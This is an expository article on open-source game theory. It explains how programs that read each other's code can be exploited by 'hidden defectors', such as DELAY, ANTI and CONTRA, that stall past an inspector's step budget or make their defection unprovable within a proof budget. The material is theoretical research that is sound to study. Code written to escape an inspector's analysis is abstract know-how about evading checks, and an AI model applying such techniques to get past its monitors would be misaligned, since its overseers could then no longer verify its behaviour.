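# Exploiting lenient programs with deliberately hard-to-analyze code

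## What does a lenient program do when it cannot tell what its opponent will do?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other's source code and then outputs an action. A central result of open-source game theory, which studies these games, is that programs that read each other can cooperate where ordinary rational players would not. Most of the programs behind that result cooperate only after an analysis of the opponent's code has shown that cooperation is safe. A lenient program instead cooperates unless the analysis finds a reason to defect. But every analysis has to stop somewhere, so a player who means to defect can submit code on which the analysis stops without an answer. Explaining why this is a serious problem for lenient programs takes some definitions and two short proofs.

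### The prisoner's dilemma, played by programs

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and collect these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither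 player gains by switching alone.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit programs to act for them instead of choosing actions directly. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and they leave the decision to programs running on a shared computer. He drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one while the other's stays fixed. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs and the programs' actions determine the payoffs.

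Since a payoff requires an action, every version of the game needs a rule for programs that never finish. Tennenholtz used a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows two options: the game can admit only programs that are sure to halt, or it can assign the others a default action, such as defection.

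Tennenholtz's own solution to the dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, even though the ordinary version of the game has no cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld notes that R. Preston McAfee had already described such a program in 1984, and J. V. Howard in 1988.

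Cooperating only with exact copies is also extremely brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) imagines someone from a different community writing a slightly different version of the program. The two programs follow the same policy, but they defect on each other because their texts differ. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) gives a real example of such a difference. Howard and McAfee both invented copy-only cooperation, but Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. If the two programs had played each other, each would have defected and received 1. A programmer can soften the rule by adding a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that two programs would then cooperate only if their programmers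 had anticipated each other.

A player cares about how the opponent's program will act, but the exact wording of its code is a poor guide to that. Later authors therefore turned to programs, here called inspectors, that analyze the opponent's code to predict its behaviour before choosing their own action.

### Simulation, proof search and the budget

An inspector can run the opponent's program with the inspector's own source code as input, then respond to the output. Simulation doesn't require understanding how the opponent works, so Cooper and colleagues favour it against programs such as large neural networks, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about.

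Simulation can fail when the opponent is also a simulator. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, without any level returning an answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) dismisses naive simulation for this reason. Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot (2019) avoids the endless loop by cooperating with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its action. When two such programs meet, each level has a chance ε of being the last, so if ε is one in ten, the chain runs ten levels deep on average before returning an answer. This solves the problem between programs of this type, but simulating arbitrary code can take as long as the code itself runs, so an inspector that must act by a deadline has to cap the number of steps it simulates.

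Alternatively, the inspector can reason about the code without running it, by looking for a formal proof of a sentence such as "this opponent defects against me". A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs once each program is encoded as a number. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a brute-force search. Its inspectors go through all strings of characters in alphabetical order, up to a maximum length k, and pass each one to a proof checker.

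The limit k is necessary because no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. As Oesterheld remarks, an inspector without a limit is therefore not a computer program in the usual sense. The limit does little to make the search practical, since an alphabet of 100 characters gives about 10²⁰ strings of length ten, and the number grows exponentially with length. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this inefficiency but say that a more efficient search order would not change their results. Theorists usually work out mathematically what the search would find instead of running the programs.

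An inspector's budget is the number of simulation steps, or the length of proof, that it will try before it stops. Simulation and proof search are related because, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a completed simulation is itself a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. But a proof can be much shorter than the run it describes, so a program may exhaust one kind of budget and not the other.

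### Three verdicts and two defaults

Within its budget, an inspector can establish that the opponent cooperates or that it defects. If it establishes neither, the inspection is inconclusive, which describes only the state of the inspection. If the opponent is a deterministic program that halts, it will take one particular action, and a longer search might have shown which.

Duclaux and colleagues carefully distinguish having no proof that the opponent defects from having a proof that it does not defect. The two are easy to confuse, but the second is stronger, because a sentence and its negation can both lack a proof of length k or less.

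An inspector can rely on soundness, which means that every statement the proof system proves is true. Peano arithmetic is sound because the whole numbers satisfy its axioms and its rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. So if a search finds a proof of "this opponent defects", the opponent does defect. But a search can fail even when the opponent defects, because a true statement may have no proof, or its shortest proof may be too long for the search budget.

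An inspector therefore needs an instruction for what to do when its search finds nothing. A strict program defects by default in that case, and a lenient one cooperates. Critch and colleagues study a lenient program, CUPOD(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), and a strict one, DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Duclaux and colleagues call the same programs CupodBot and DupocBot.

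```
CUPOD(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search every proof of up to k characters for a proof that
        "the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)"
    if the search finds one:  defect
    otherwise:                cooperate

DUPOC(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search every proof of up to k characters for a proof that
        "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)"
    if the search finds one:  cooperate
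    otherwise:                defect
```

Each program searches for a proof of only one statement. CUPOD searches only for a proof that its opponent will defect, so it treats a transparently cooperative opponent the same way as one it cannot analyze. When CUPOD cooperates, either the opponent was not going to defect, or it was and the proof was too long for CUPOD's search limit.

Critch and colleagues show the second possibility with a simple opponent, a program that ignores its input and always defects. A human reader can see at a glance that this program will defect, but CUPOD(10) can only search for proofs of up to ten characters. The sentence it needs to prove is already longer than that, and in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify, no proof is shorter than its conclusion. The search therefore fails and CUPOD(10) cooperates by default, so it gets a payoff of 0 and the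 defector gets 5.

With a budget of a billion characters, CUPOD(10⁹) finds the required proof and defects, and both players get 1. Critch and colleagues put that budget at around 200,000 pages, and they reckon that a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand. The opponent's code is the same in both matches, and its author did not try to disguise it, so the first inspection was inconclusive because the budget was too small. Whether an inspection is inconclusive depends on both the code and the budget, and some code can be too hard to analyze even with a budget that looks enormous.

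### What each program guarantees

Two guarantees follow directly from soundness, and Critch and colleagues prove both.

CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, meaning it never defects when the opponent cooperates. It defects only if its search finds a proof that the opponent defects, and because the proof system is sound, the opponent does defect in that case.

DUPOC(k) is never exploited, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only if its search finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and because the proof system is sound, the opponent then does cooperate.

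Neither argument mentions the size of k or anything about how the opponent's author wrote the code. The guarantees hold for a budget of ten characters as firmly as for a billion. Soundness is the one assumption, and Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed the guarantee for DUPOC in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In terms of payoffs:

| Program | Outcome it rules out | Outcomes still possible (own payoff) | Worst case |
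|---|---|---|---|
| CUPOD(k) | defecting on a cooperator | both cooperate (3), both defect (1), cooperating with a defector (0) | 0 |
| DUPOC(k) | cooperating with a defector | both cooperate (3), both defect (1), defecting on a cooperator (5) | 1 |

The proofs mirror each other, but DUPOC's guarantee protects the player who submits it, while CUPOD's protects the opponent. Barasz and colleagues call a program with DUPOC's property unexploitable. A player who submits CUPOD has no such guarantee and can only hope that the budget is large enough for the opponents it meets.

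### The case for leniency

The argument for submitting a lenient program, which seems an odd choice given that table, starts with opponents that are hard to analyze for innocent reasons.

Two strict programs can both defect even when their authors would be content with mutual cooperation and neither is trying to cheat the other. This happens when each program is too complicated for the other to analyze within its budget. Neither search finds a proof, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of R − P = 2. The strict default causes the whole loss, and a larger budget would prevent it only if proofs of tolerable length exist. If both programs had a lenient default and were just as hard to analyze, both would cooperate and each player would get 3.

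Critch and colleagues regard the strict program's behaviour here as a merit. A DUPOC does not cooperate with an opponent made of what they call "spaghetti code", however cooperative that opponent might be, and this gives programmers a motive to write legible programs, meaning ones an inspector can verify within its budget. The incentive makes sense when the programmer is to blame for the tangled code. It is harsher on an honest program that is complicated because of what it has to compute. Such a program would return cooperation for cooperation, but its programmer cannot simplify it into something with a short proof, any more than the owner of a large neural network can, so a strict inspector will never cooperate with it.

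Leniency has an advantage only if the unreadable opponent reciprocates. Against a program that always cooperates, defecting would have scored 5. One player also cannot secure the gain alone. If only one of the two unreadable strict programs above becomes lenient, the other still finds no proof and defects, and the lenient player drops from 1 to 0. The benefit is limited to opponents that the inspector cannot read, and it depends on why they are unreadable. Critch and colleagues compare CUPOD to institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well enough to predict defection. They advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to become more like DUPOC first. Surprisingly, two CUPODs with large budgets defect on each other.

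A dishonest author can try to exploit CUPOD(k) by writing a program that defects against it, but whose defection cannot be proved within k characters. The value of k is written in CUPOD's source code, so the author knows how long a proof the search can find. Such a program, called a hidden defector, would earn 5. Cooperation with CUPOD(k) is a program equilibrium only if no program can earn more than 3 against it with k held fixed, so a hidden defector would break the equilibrium. Increasing k was enough against the program that always defects because that program's code stayed the same, but an author can write a new hidden defector for the larger k if suitable code exists. A failed search does not distinguish a hidden defector from an honest complex program, since both exhaust the budget without yielding a proof, and CUPOD(k) cooperates with both.

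## How does a program outlast a simulation?

If the inspector works by simulation, a hidden defector is easy to write, because it only has to run for longer than the inspector's budget. Let SIM(s) be a lenient inspector that simulates its opponent for at most s steps, and let DELAY(s) be a program that wastes time before it defects:

```
SIM(s), on reading the opponent's code:
    run the opponent on SIM(s)'s own code, for up to s steps
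    if it returns "cooperate":            cooperate
    if it returns "defect":               defect
    if it is still running after s steps: cooperate

DELAY(s), on reading the opponent's code:
    count from 1 to s + 1, one number per step
    defect
```

When these two programs meet, SIM(s) simulates DELAY(s) for s steps. The simulated program is still counting at that point, so SIM(s) stops without an answer and cooperates by default. The real DELAY(s) finishes counting and defects, so it scores 5 and SIM(s) scores 0. The code is simple enough that a human reader can see it ends in defection. A proof search with a modest limit could prove this too, since a short argument shows that a counting loop ends however high it counts.

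The defector needs little extra code or time to outlast the simulation. Its author can read s in the inspector's source code, and a budget of a billion steps adds only about ten characters to the defector's program. A billion simple steps take perhaps a second on an ordinary processor, and the author gets 5 instead of the 3 that cooperation would have earned. Raising the budget tenfold doesn't help the inspector much, because the defector's author can respond by adding one digit. Both programs then run ten times as long, and the inspector also takes up to ten times as long on every other slow opponent, including the honest ones.

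The attack depends on the last line of SIM(s). If that line were "defect", DELAY(s) would earn 1, the same as a program that defects immediately.

### The advantage of the longer budget

A delaying defector cannot outlast the inspector if the inspector can run for longer than its opponent is allowed to. Suppose opponents must answer within t steps and the inspector can simulate more than t. The defector then reaches its last line during the simulation, so the inspector detects the defection and defects too, and both players get 1. The inspector can also correctly predict any other deterministic opponent that does not itself simulate. The simulation ends within the budget, so the inspector never needs its default, and the simulated action is the one the opponent will really take because a deterministic program always does the same thing on the same input.

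An opponent that randomizes is harder to predict by simulation, because one simulation gives only a sample of its behaviour. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program is fair. A program that is greedy a quarter of the time passes this check three times in four and averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run two independent simulations instead and send the money only if both are fair. The same program then averages about $1.69, and no other rate of greed earns more than always being fair.

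Of two deterministic programs, at most one can finish simulating the other. A simulator takes at least one step for every step of the program it simulates, and a few more to act on the result. So if program A simulates program B to the end, A's run must be longer than B's. If B also simulated A to the end, B's run would have to be longer than A's, which is a contradiction.

If two programs simulate each other without budgets, neither finishes. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that running the opponent and copying its action would work if only one player used such a program and submitted it first. The other player would then choose between a program that cooperates, for a payoff of 3, and one that defects, for a payoff of 1.

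Budgets stop the regress, but the outcome then depends on what each program does by default when its budget runs out. Two simulators with the same budget both run out of steps before either can predict the other's move. They both cooperate if they are lenient and both defect if they are strict.

Suppose that program A has a budget of a million steps and lenient program B has a budget of a thousand. B runs out of steps while simulating A, so it cooperates by default. A has enough steps to simulate this process, including B's final decision. If A defects against any opponent that it finds cooperating, A earns 5 and B earns 0. A outlasts B's simulation without an idle loop like the one in DELAY(s), because simulating B takes more steps than B has in its budget.

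### The ε-grounded fair bot

The ε-grounded fair bot in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the regress by cooperating outright with probability ε and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its action. The argument about run lengths does not rule this out, because the simulated run and the real run use different random draws. A program's simulated run can therefore be much shorter than its real one.

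When two of these bots meet, the first simulation happens with probability 1 − ε, a second inside it with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The expected number of nested simulations is the sum of these probabilities, (1 − ε)/ε, which is about 1/ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.05 it is 19. The innermost program always cooperates and each program above it copies that action, so both players get 3.

A program that always defects gets T when the random exit occurs and P otherwise, so its expected payoff is εT + (1 − ε)P. With T = 5, P = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 1.2. Cooperating would earn it 3, and with these payoffs cooperation is better for any ε below one half.

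Adding a delay does not raise the defector's payoff. The bot has no step budget, so it never reaches an inconclusive verdict that a defector could exploit. It runs DELAY(s) to the end, however large s is, and copies the defection. An opponent that never halts would keep the bot running forever too, unless the random exit happened first. Under a rule that counts non-halting programs as defecting, looping forever also earns 1.2.

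The ε-grounded bot's weakness is its running time. Filan objects that two of these bots spend a long time simulating each other without gaining any information, and that a smaller ε makes this take longer. A proof that the two programs cooperate doesn't get longer as ε shrinks. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOC programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if the search happened to try the right proof first. Oesterheld largely agrees with Filan and suggests that a compiler could detect that the opponent is another ε-grounded bot, draw the number of simulation levels at random from the right distribution, and skip the simulations. But this only works for patterns that the compiler's author anticipated.

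### What happens when the bot has a time limit

If the bot has to act by a deadline, it again needs either a lenient or a strict default. If it cooperates when time runs out, a defector that delays long enough earns 5 in every game. If it defects, the defector earns 1.2 again, but honest bots will sometimes defect on each other because their chain of simulations takes too long.

The size of that loss depends on ε. Suppose the deadline allows 100 nested simulations. Two honest bots need more than that with probability q = (1 − ε)¹⁰¹. Each bot draws its own random numbers, so under a strict default each independently defects with probability q. Each player's expected payoff is then 3(1 − q)² + 5q(1 − q) + q², or 3 − q − q².

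| ε | Always-defector's payoff | Expected nested simulations | Chance that 100 are too few (q) | Payoff to each of two strict bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 9 | 0.002% | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 19 | 0.6% | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 99 | 36% | 2.51 |
| 0.001 | 1.004 | 999 | 90% | 1.28 |

At ε = 0.05, the strict default barely lowers the honest bots' payoffs, so a lenient default would gain them very little and expose them to opponents that stall. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the defector's payoff by less than 0.2, but at this deadline it destroys most of the gain from cooperation. The strict default does worse when the honest opponent is slow for other reasons. If the opponent's own computation takes longer than the deadline, a strict bot defects on it whenever the random exit does not occur, whatever the value of q.

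### More players and longer memories

The bot also fails when there are more than two players. Cooper and colleagues consider the case where each program simulates both opponents. Each simulation starts two more unless it takes the random exit, so new simulations start faster than the exits can end them. A program either exits immediately or waits for both simulations to finish, so the probability p that the process ever stops satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε)p². For ε below one half, this gives p = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, the programs would fail to halt about 95% of the time.

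Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a list of random numbers and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before the first small one, so the program is two levels from the end. It runs the programs on the list with the first number removed, which puts them one level from the end, and again with the first two numbers removed, which makes them answer immediately. No chain of simulations can be more than two levels deep, however many programs there are. A program can also respond to several earlier actions instead of only the latest one.

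These programs halt with probability 1, but at small ε their expected running time is infinite, because the number of simulations multiplies at every level while the chance of reaching another level falls only slightly. Most of the simulations are duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues show that storing and reusing their results makes the expected running time finite. It then grows as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided that each program's rule for choosing its action is quick to compute.

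Their results do not cover defection by delay. They leave payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and they look for a best response only among programs that halt with probability 1. For more general simulators, they also exclude programs that loop forever after finding that another program took the wrong action. They impose no deadline, so a program gains nothing from a finite delay.

Cooper and colleagues identify a way to evade simulation without using delay, and demonstrate it with three pirates dividing treasure. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and decides using a random number that the other programs never remove from the list. Each of the others simulates the first pirate's program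 using its own random numbers. Each finds a defector three times out of four and hires a lawyer, but this result is independent of what the first pirate actually does and of what the other program finds. Both therefore hire lawyers in only 9/16 of games, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, so deviating beats cooperating in both cases.

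A list of random numbers shared by all the programs solves this problem, because the simulations then match what the programs really do. With shared randomness, simulators can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates.

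The pirates' trick does not help against the ε-grounded bot in the prisoner's dilemma. At ε = 0.05, a program that defects with probability q earns 3 − 0.85q − 0.95q², so any amount of defection lowers its payoff.

Cooper and colleagues suggest sharing randomness by having each player put a random seed in the submitted program. The programs could then combine the seeds to generate the list. But finite seeds limit the number of levels, and a program that detected it was at the maximum level could rule out being inside a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, exploiting this would take too much computation, because the player would have to compute every possible list.

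### An attempt to do without nested simulation

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid these chains by checking whether the opponent is "nice" instead of predicting its move. A program is nice if it does not try to exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. An inspector that cooperates with nice programs and defects against all others would itself be nice, so two such inspectors ought to cooperate without simulating each other.

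The post begins with a simple test in which the inspector runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates and checks that the opponent cooperates too. An exploiter can pass this test by detecting it. The exploiter in the post runs the program it faces on an empty input. The always-cooperating program ignores its input and returns "cooperate", so the exploiter cooperates. The real inspector crashes because it has no opponent to run, so the exploiter defects. Any test against such a naive program has this flaw, since the opponent can read the code it faces and distinguish the test from the real game.

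The next version replaces each of the opponent's calls to the inspector with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program can still defect. The ε-grounded bot passes easily, because both branches of its code now end in cooperation. But so does an exploiter that runs the inspector against an always-defecting program and cooperates only if the inspector cooperates there. In the real game, the inspector would defect in that run, so the exploiter would defect too, but the edit changes the run's result to "cooperate". The post fixes this by replacing only the calls in which the opponent runs the inspector on the opponent's own code. The fix would also have to ban copying or renaming the inspector within the program, since either could hide such a call from the edit.

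Even with these repairs, two copies of the inspector defect against each other. Neither copy contains a call that the edit could replace, so the analysis reaches no conclusion and both fall back on their strict default.

A program called BudgetBot remains a problem. It simulates its opponent for one second and copies the result, or defects if time runs out. Its author wrote it to return cooperation and did not intend to exploit anyone. The inspector removes the slow part of BudgetBot before examining it, so it certifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. In the real game, BudgetBot may need more than a second to simulate the inspector. If so, it defects and earns 5, and the inspector gets 0 because the version it examined lacked the slow part.

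A commenter on the post proposes giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, or "gas", part of which it passes on to any program it simulates. This would limit the total running time. But if programs could read their remaining gas, a program could detect the real game by its full allowance and defect only there. Each program would also need an instruction for what to do when the gas ran out.

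## Why can a proof search miss a certain defection?

The counting loop in DELAY(s) defeats a simulation but not a proof search, because a short proof covers the whole count at once. To exploit CUPOD(k), an author needs a program that defects but can't be proved to defect in k characters or fewer.

A proof search can miss a program's defection, but only when every proof of it is too long. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which leaves some true statements of arithmetic without any proof, is not the reason. A program that returns "defect" on a given input does so after a finite computation, and writing out that computation proves the result.

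### Writing a run out as a proof

A proof of this kind starts with the program's initial state. Each later line gives the state after one more step and cites the rule that produces it, until the last line contains the output. In t steps a simple machine can change at most t cells of its memory, so a record of every state takes roughly t² symbols, and the formal justification of each line adds more. The total length, p(t), is still polynomial in t, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of t.

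Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, applies this bound to proof checking. If a text proves a sentence, then even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it does, and the length of this second proof is polynomial in the lengths of the text and the sentence. Critch and colleagues assume that the second proof is longer only by a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their own system, and the proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of their Lean code. The bound is an upper limit, so the second proof could usually be far shorter.

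An exhaustive search up to length k therefore catches every defector that runs for t steps, provided p(t) is at most k. If p(t) were t², a search up to a billion characters would cover runs of up to about 31,600 steps. If it were t³, the same search would cover runs of up to 1,000 steps. To stay hidden, a defector has to run for longer than that and leave no shortcut of the kind that reveals DELAY(s)'s defection.

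The bound assumes that the defector's code is short. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, no proof is shorter than its conclusion, and the conclusion must include an expression built from the opponent's code. If an author added more than k characters of unused code to a program that always defects, the conclusion alone would exceed the proof budget. With a budget of a billion characters, the file would be about a gigabyte. This trick is easy to counter. Critch and colleagues give the proof checker the opponent's code separately and refer to it as "opp" in the conclusion, so padding the code does not make the conclusion longer. An inspector could also defect against any program above a certain size.

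### The cost of an exhaustive search

An exhaustive search could not get far even on a very fast machine. A machine that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the beginning of the universe would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that covers every string of up to 17 characters. The sentence that CUPOD looks for is already 24 characters long in the notation of Critch and colleagues. No CUPOD that anyone could build to search this way would catch even the program that always defects.

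A simulator's running time grows only in proportion to its budget, but a proof search's running time grows much faster as it covers longer proofs. Checking a proof is quick, so the time goes into finding one. A method that found a proof of length k whenever one exists, in time polynomial in k, would show that P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists expect P to equal NP. In practice, an exhaustive search could therefore cover only very short proofs.

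### What a better search order repairs

Critch and colleagues reply that nobody has to search alphabetically, since existing proof software such as HOL and Coq uses heuristics to try promising steps first. They conjecture that two DUPOCs built on such software could establish mutual cooperation on an ordinary home computer, but leave this as an open problem. They also expect verification to get slower as the two implementations are allowed to differ more.

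This is a good answer for DUPOC, which cooperates as soon as its search succeeds. If a proof exists in a form the programmer expected, searching in the right order finds it early, and an opponent could make the search unnecessary by supplying the proof with its code. But CUPOD cooperates only after its search has failed, and an exhaustive search fails only after trying every candidate. Changing the order doesn't reduce the number of candidates, so CUPOD has to run the full exponential search each time it cooperates.

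CUPOD could reduce its computation by also searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates and stopping if it finds one. A sound system that proves cooperation cannot also prove defection, so the rest of the search would be pointless. This helps with programs whose cooperation is easy to prove, but CUPOD would still have to run the whole search against an honest program that is too complex for such a proof.

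In practice, a lenient inspector with a heuristic search would stop after a set time instead of finishing the list, so it would no longer be guaranteed to find every defection that has a proof of length k or less. The heuristic is part of the inspector's code, so a defector's author can read it and write a program whose proof is short but comes late in the search order. Heuristics let the inspector look for much longer proofs, but they also make the defector's task easier, because the inspector can now miss a defection whose proof is either too long or too hard to find. Changing the search order doesn't help when the defection has no proof of length k or less.

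### A defector without a short proof

Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot that does the opposite of whatever it can prove about itself. They use it to show that a program's failed search can be impossible to prove within the same budget. Their version plays against a copy of itself. Changing the opponent named in its sentence turns it into a hidden defector:

```
ANTI(k), on reading the opponent's code:
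    search every proof of up to k characters for a proof that
        "ANTI(k) defects against CUPOD(k)"
    if the search finds one:  cooperate
    otherwise:                defect
```

The quoted sentence has no proof of k characters or fewer. If it had one, ANTI(k) would find it and cooperate, which would make the sentence false. But the proof system is sound, so it cannot prove a false sentence. ANTI(k)'s search therefore fails, so ANTI(k) defects. CUPOD(k) searches the same proofs for the same sentence, so it also finds nothing and cooperates. ANTI(k) earns 5 and CUPOD(k) earns 0 for every k.

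This argument is only a few lines long, but CUPOD(k) can't find it. The argument uses the soundness of the proof system, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. A proof inside the system has to show in some other way that ANTI(k)'s search finds nothing, and every such proof takes more than k characters.

### Searching for a contradiction

ANTI(k) has to mention CUPOD(k) in its own code. A program that defects against everyone can hide in a similar way by looking for a contradiction in the inspector's proof system:

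```
CONTRA(n), on reading the opponent's code:
    search every proof of up to n characters for a proof that
        "0 = 1"
    if the search finds one:  cooperate
    otherwise:                defect
```

Since the system is sound, no proof of "0 = 1" exists and CONTRA(n) always defects. If the two actions were swapped, the program would always cooperate, and its cooperation would be equally hard to prove.

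Logicians write Con(n) for the sentence "no proof of a contradiction has length n or less". Anyone who can prove that CONTRA(n) defects can prove Con(n) with a few more lines, because CONTRA(n) cooperates if it finds a contradiction. Those lines include the number n, which takes only as many characters as it has digits. So if Con(n) has no short proof, there is no short proof that CONTRA(n) defects.

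Harvey Friedman showed in unpublished work in 1979 that a proof of Con(n) in the system itself needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Pudlák published similar estimates in 1986 and explains the idea behind them. The argument starts from a sentence δ(n) that means "δ(n) has no proof of length n or less". The reasoning used for ANTI(k) shows that δ(n) is true and that all its proofs are longer than n.

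Suppose δ(n) had a proof of length n or less. By the bound on written-out runs, the system could then use that proof to prove δ(n) false in at most about p(n) symbols. The proof and the refutation together would be a contradiction of roughly that length. So if the system has no contradiction of length p(n), δ(n) must be true, and the system has a short proof of this implication. A proof of Con(p(n)) therefore cannot be much shorter than n, because combining it with that short proof would otherwise give δ(n) a proof that is too short.

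If p(n) is n^d, this makes ε about 1/d. The cheaper it is to verify a proof inside the system, the longer the proofs of consistency have to be. CONTRA(n) escapes a budget of k once n^ε exceeds k, which happens when n exceeds k^d. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Symbols needed to verify a proof of length n | ε | n that escapes k = 1,000 | n that escapes k = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
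| about n | about 1 | about 10³ | about 10⁹ |
| n² | 1/2 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| n¹⁶ | 1/16 | 10⁴⁸ | 10¹⁴⁴ |

The first row is close to a result that Pudlák reports for systems that allow an object to be named once its existence is proved. In those systems, the minimum grows at least as fast as n/log² n. The last row uses the degree that Duclaux and colleagues proved. Even there, n has only 145 digits, so the defector's code stays short.

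A smaller n might also work, but not an arbitrarily small one. Pudlák showed that Peano arithmetic has proofs of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n. A short proof can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and Peano arithmetic can define truth for those formulas and check that each line of the proof is true. So for any fixed n, a search with a large enough budget can prove that CONTRA(n) defects. When n is close to k, the outcome may depend on whether Peano arithmetic can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues describe as an open question. A programmer who wants to be sure of escaping detection can choose a larger n from the table.

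These defectors take a very long time to run. CONTRA(n) has to search every string of up to n characters, about 100ⁿ of them. At k = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, the inspector tries about 100¹⁰⁰⁰ strings and the defector about 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. ANTI(k) is faster, but it still has to search as many strings as CUPOD(k). No faster method can replace the search, since a short run would have a short proof of defection. These programs show that CUPOD(k) is exploitable for every k in a game that only requires programs to halt, but no real machine could finish running them except at budgets too small to matter.

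### Adding axioms

The inspector could add an axiom that its original proof system is consistent. Substituting any number n into the axiom then proves Con(n), and Pudlák notes that the length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of n. The new inspector easily catches a CONTRA(n) that searches the old system. But the author can read the inspector's axioms as well as its budget, and can write a new version that searches the extended system for contradictions.

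The author could also search a system stronger than the inspector's. Let T be the inspector's system, and let T + Con(T) be T with the added axiom that T is consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) sets out Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. If that is right, the proofs eventually outgrow every power of n, and a smaller n would hide the defection. How much smaller depends on how fast the proofs grow. If they grew exponentially, an n proportional to the logarithm of k would be enough, and the defector's running time would fall from exponential in k to some power of k.

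A stronger system does not always have this effect. Pudlák includes a theorem by Pavel Hrubeš in which the added axiom is true and unprovable, but the consistency statements still have polynomial-length proofs. According to Pudlák, proving that some stronger system does have the effect would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Long computations with no known shortcut

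The proved bound is weak relative to the defector's running time. CONTRA(n) runs for at least 100ⁿ steps, but the bound guarantees only that its shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, which is a power of the logarithm of the running time. The length of a written-out run is a power of the running time itself. For hiding to be practical, a program's shortest proof has to be closer to the length of the written-out run.

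Many ordinary computations seem to have this property. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles a number with no known pattern. A defector could apply one to a starting number t times and then defect if the last binary digit of the result is 0. The author runs the program in advance and changes the starting number until the program defects, which takes two attempts on average. Nobody knows how to establish that last digit without going through all t steps. If t is a little over a billion, the written-out run is too long for a budget of a billion characters, but the program still finishes within minutes on an ordinary processor.

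It is only a conjecture that no shorter proof exists. Nobody has ruled out that all exponentially long computations have short certificates, which would mean that NP equals EXP. Most complexity theorists expect that the two are different, but a defector that relies on this has no guarantee like the one for ANTI(k).

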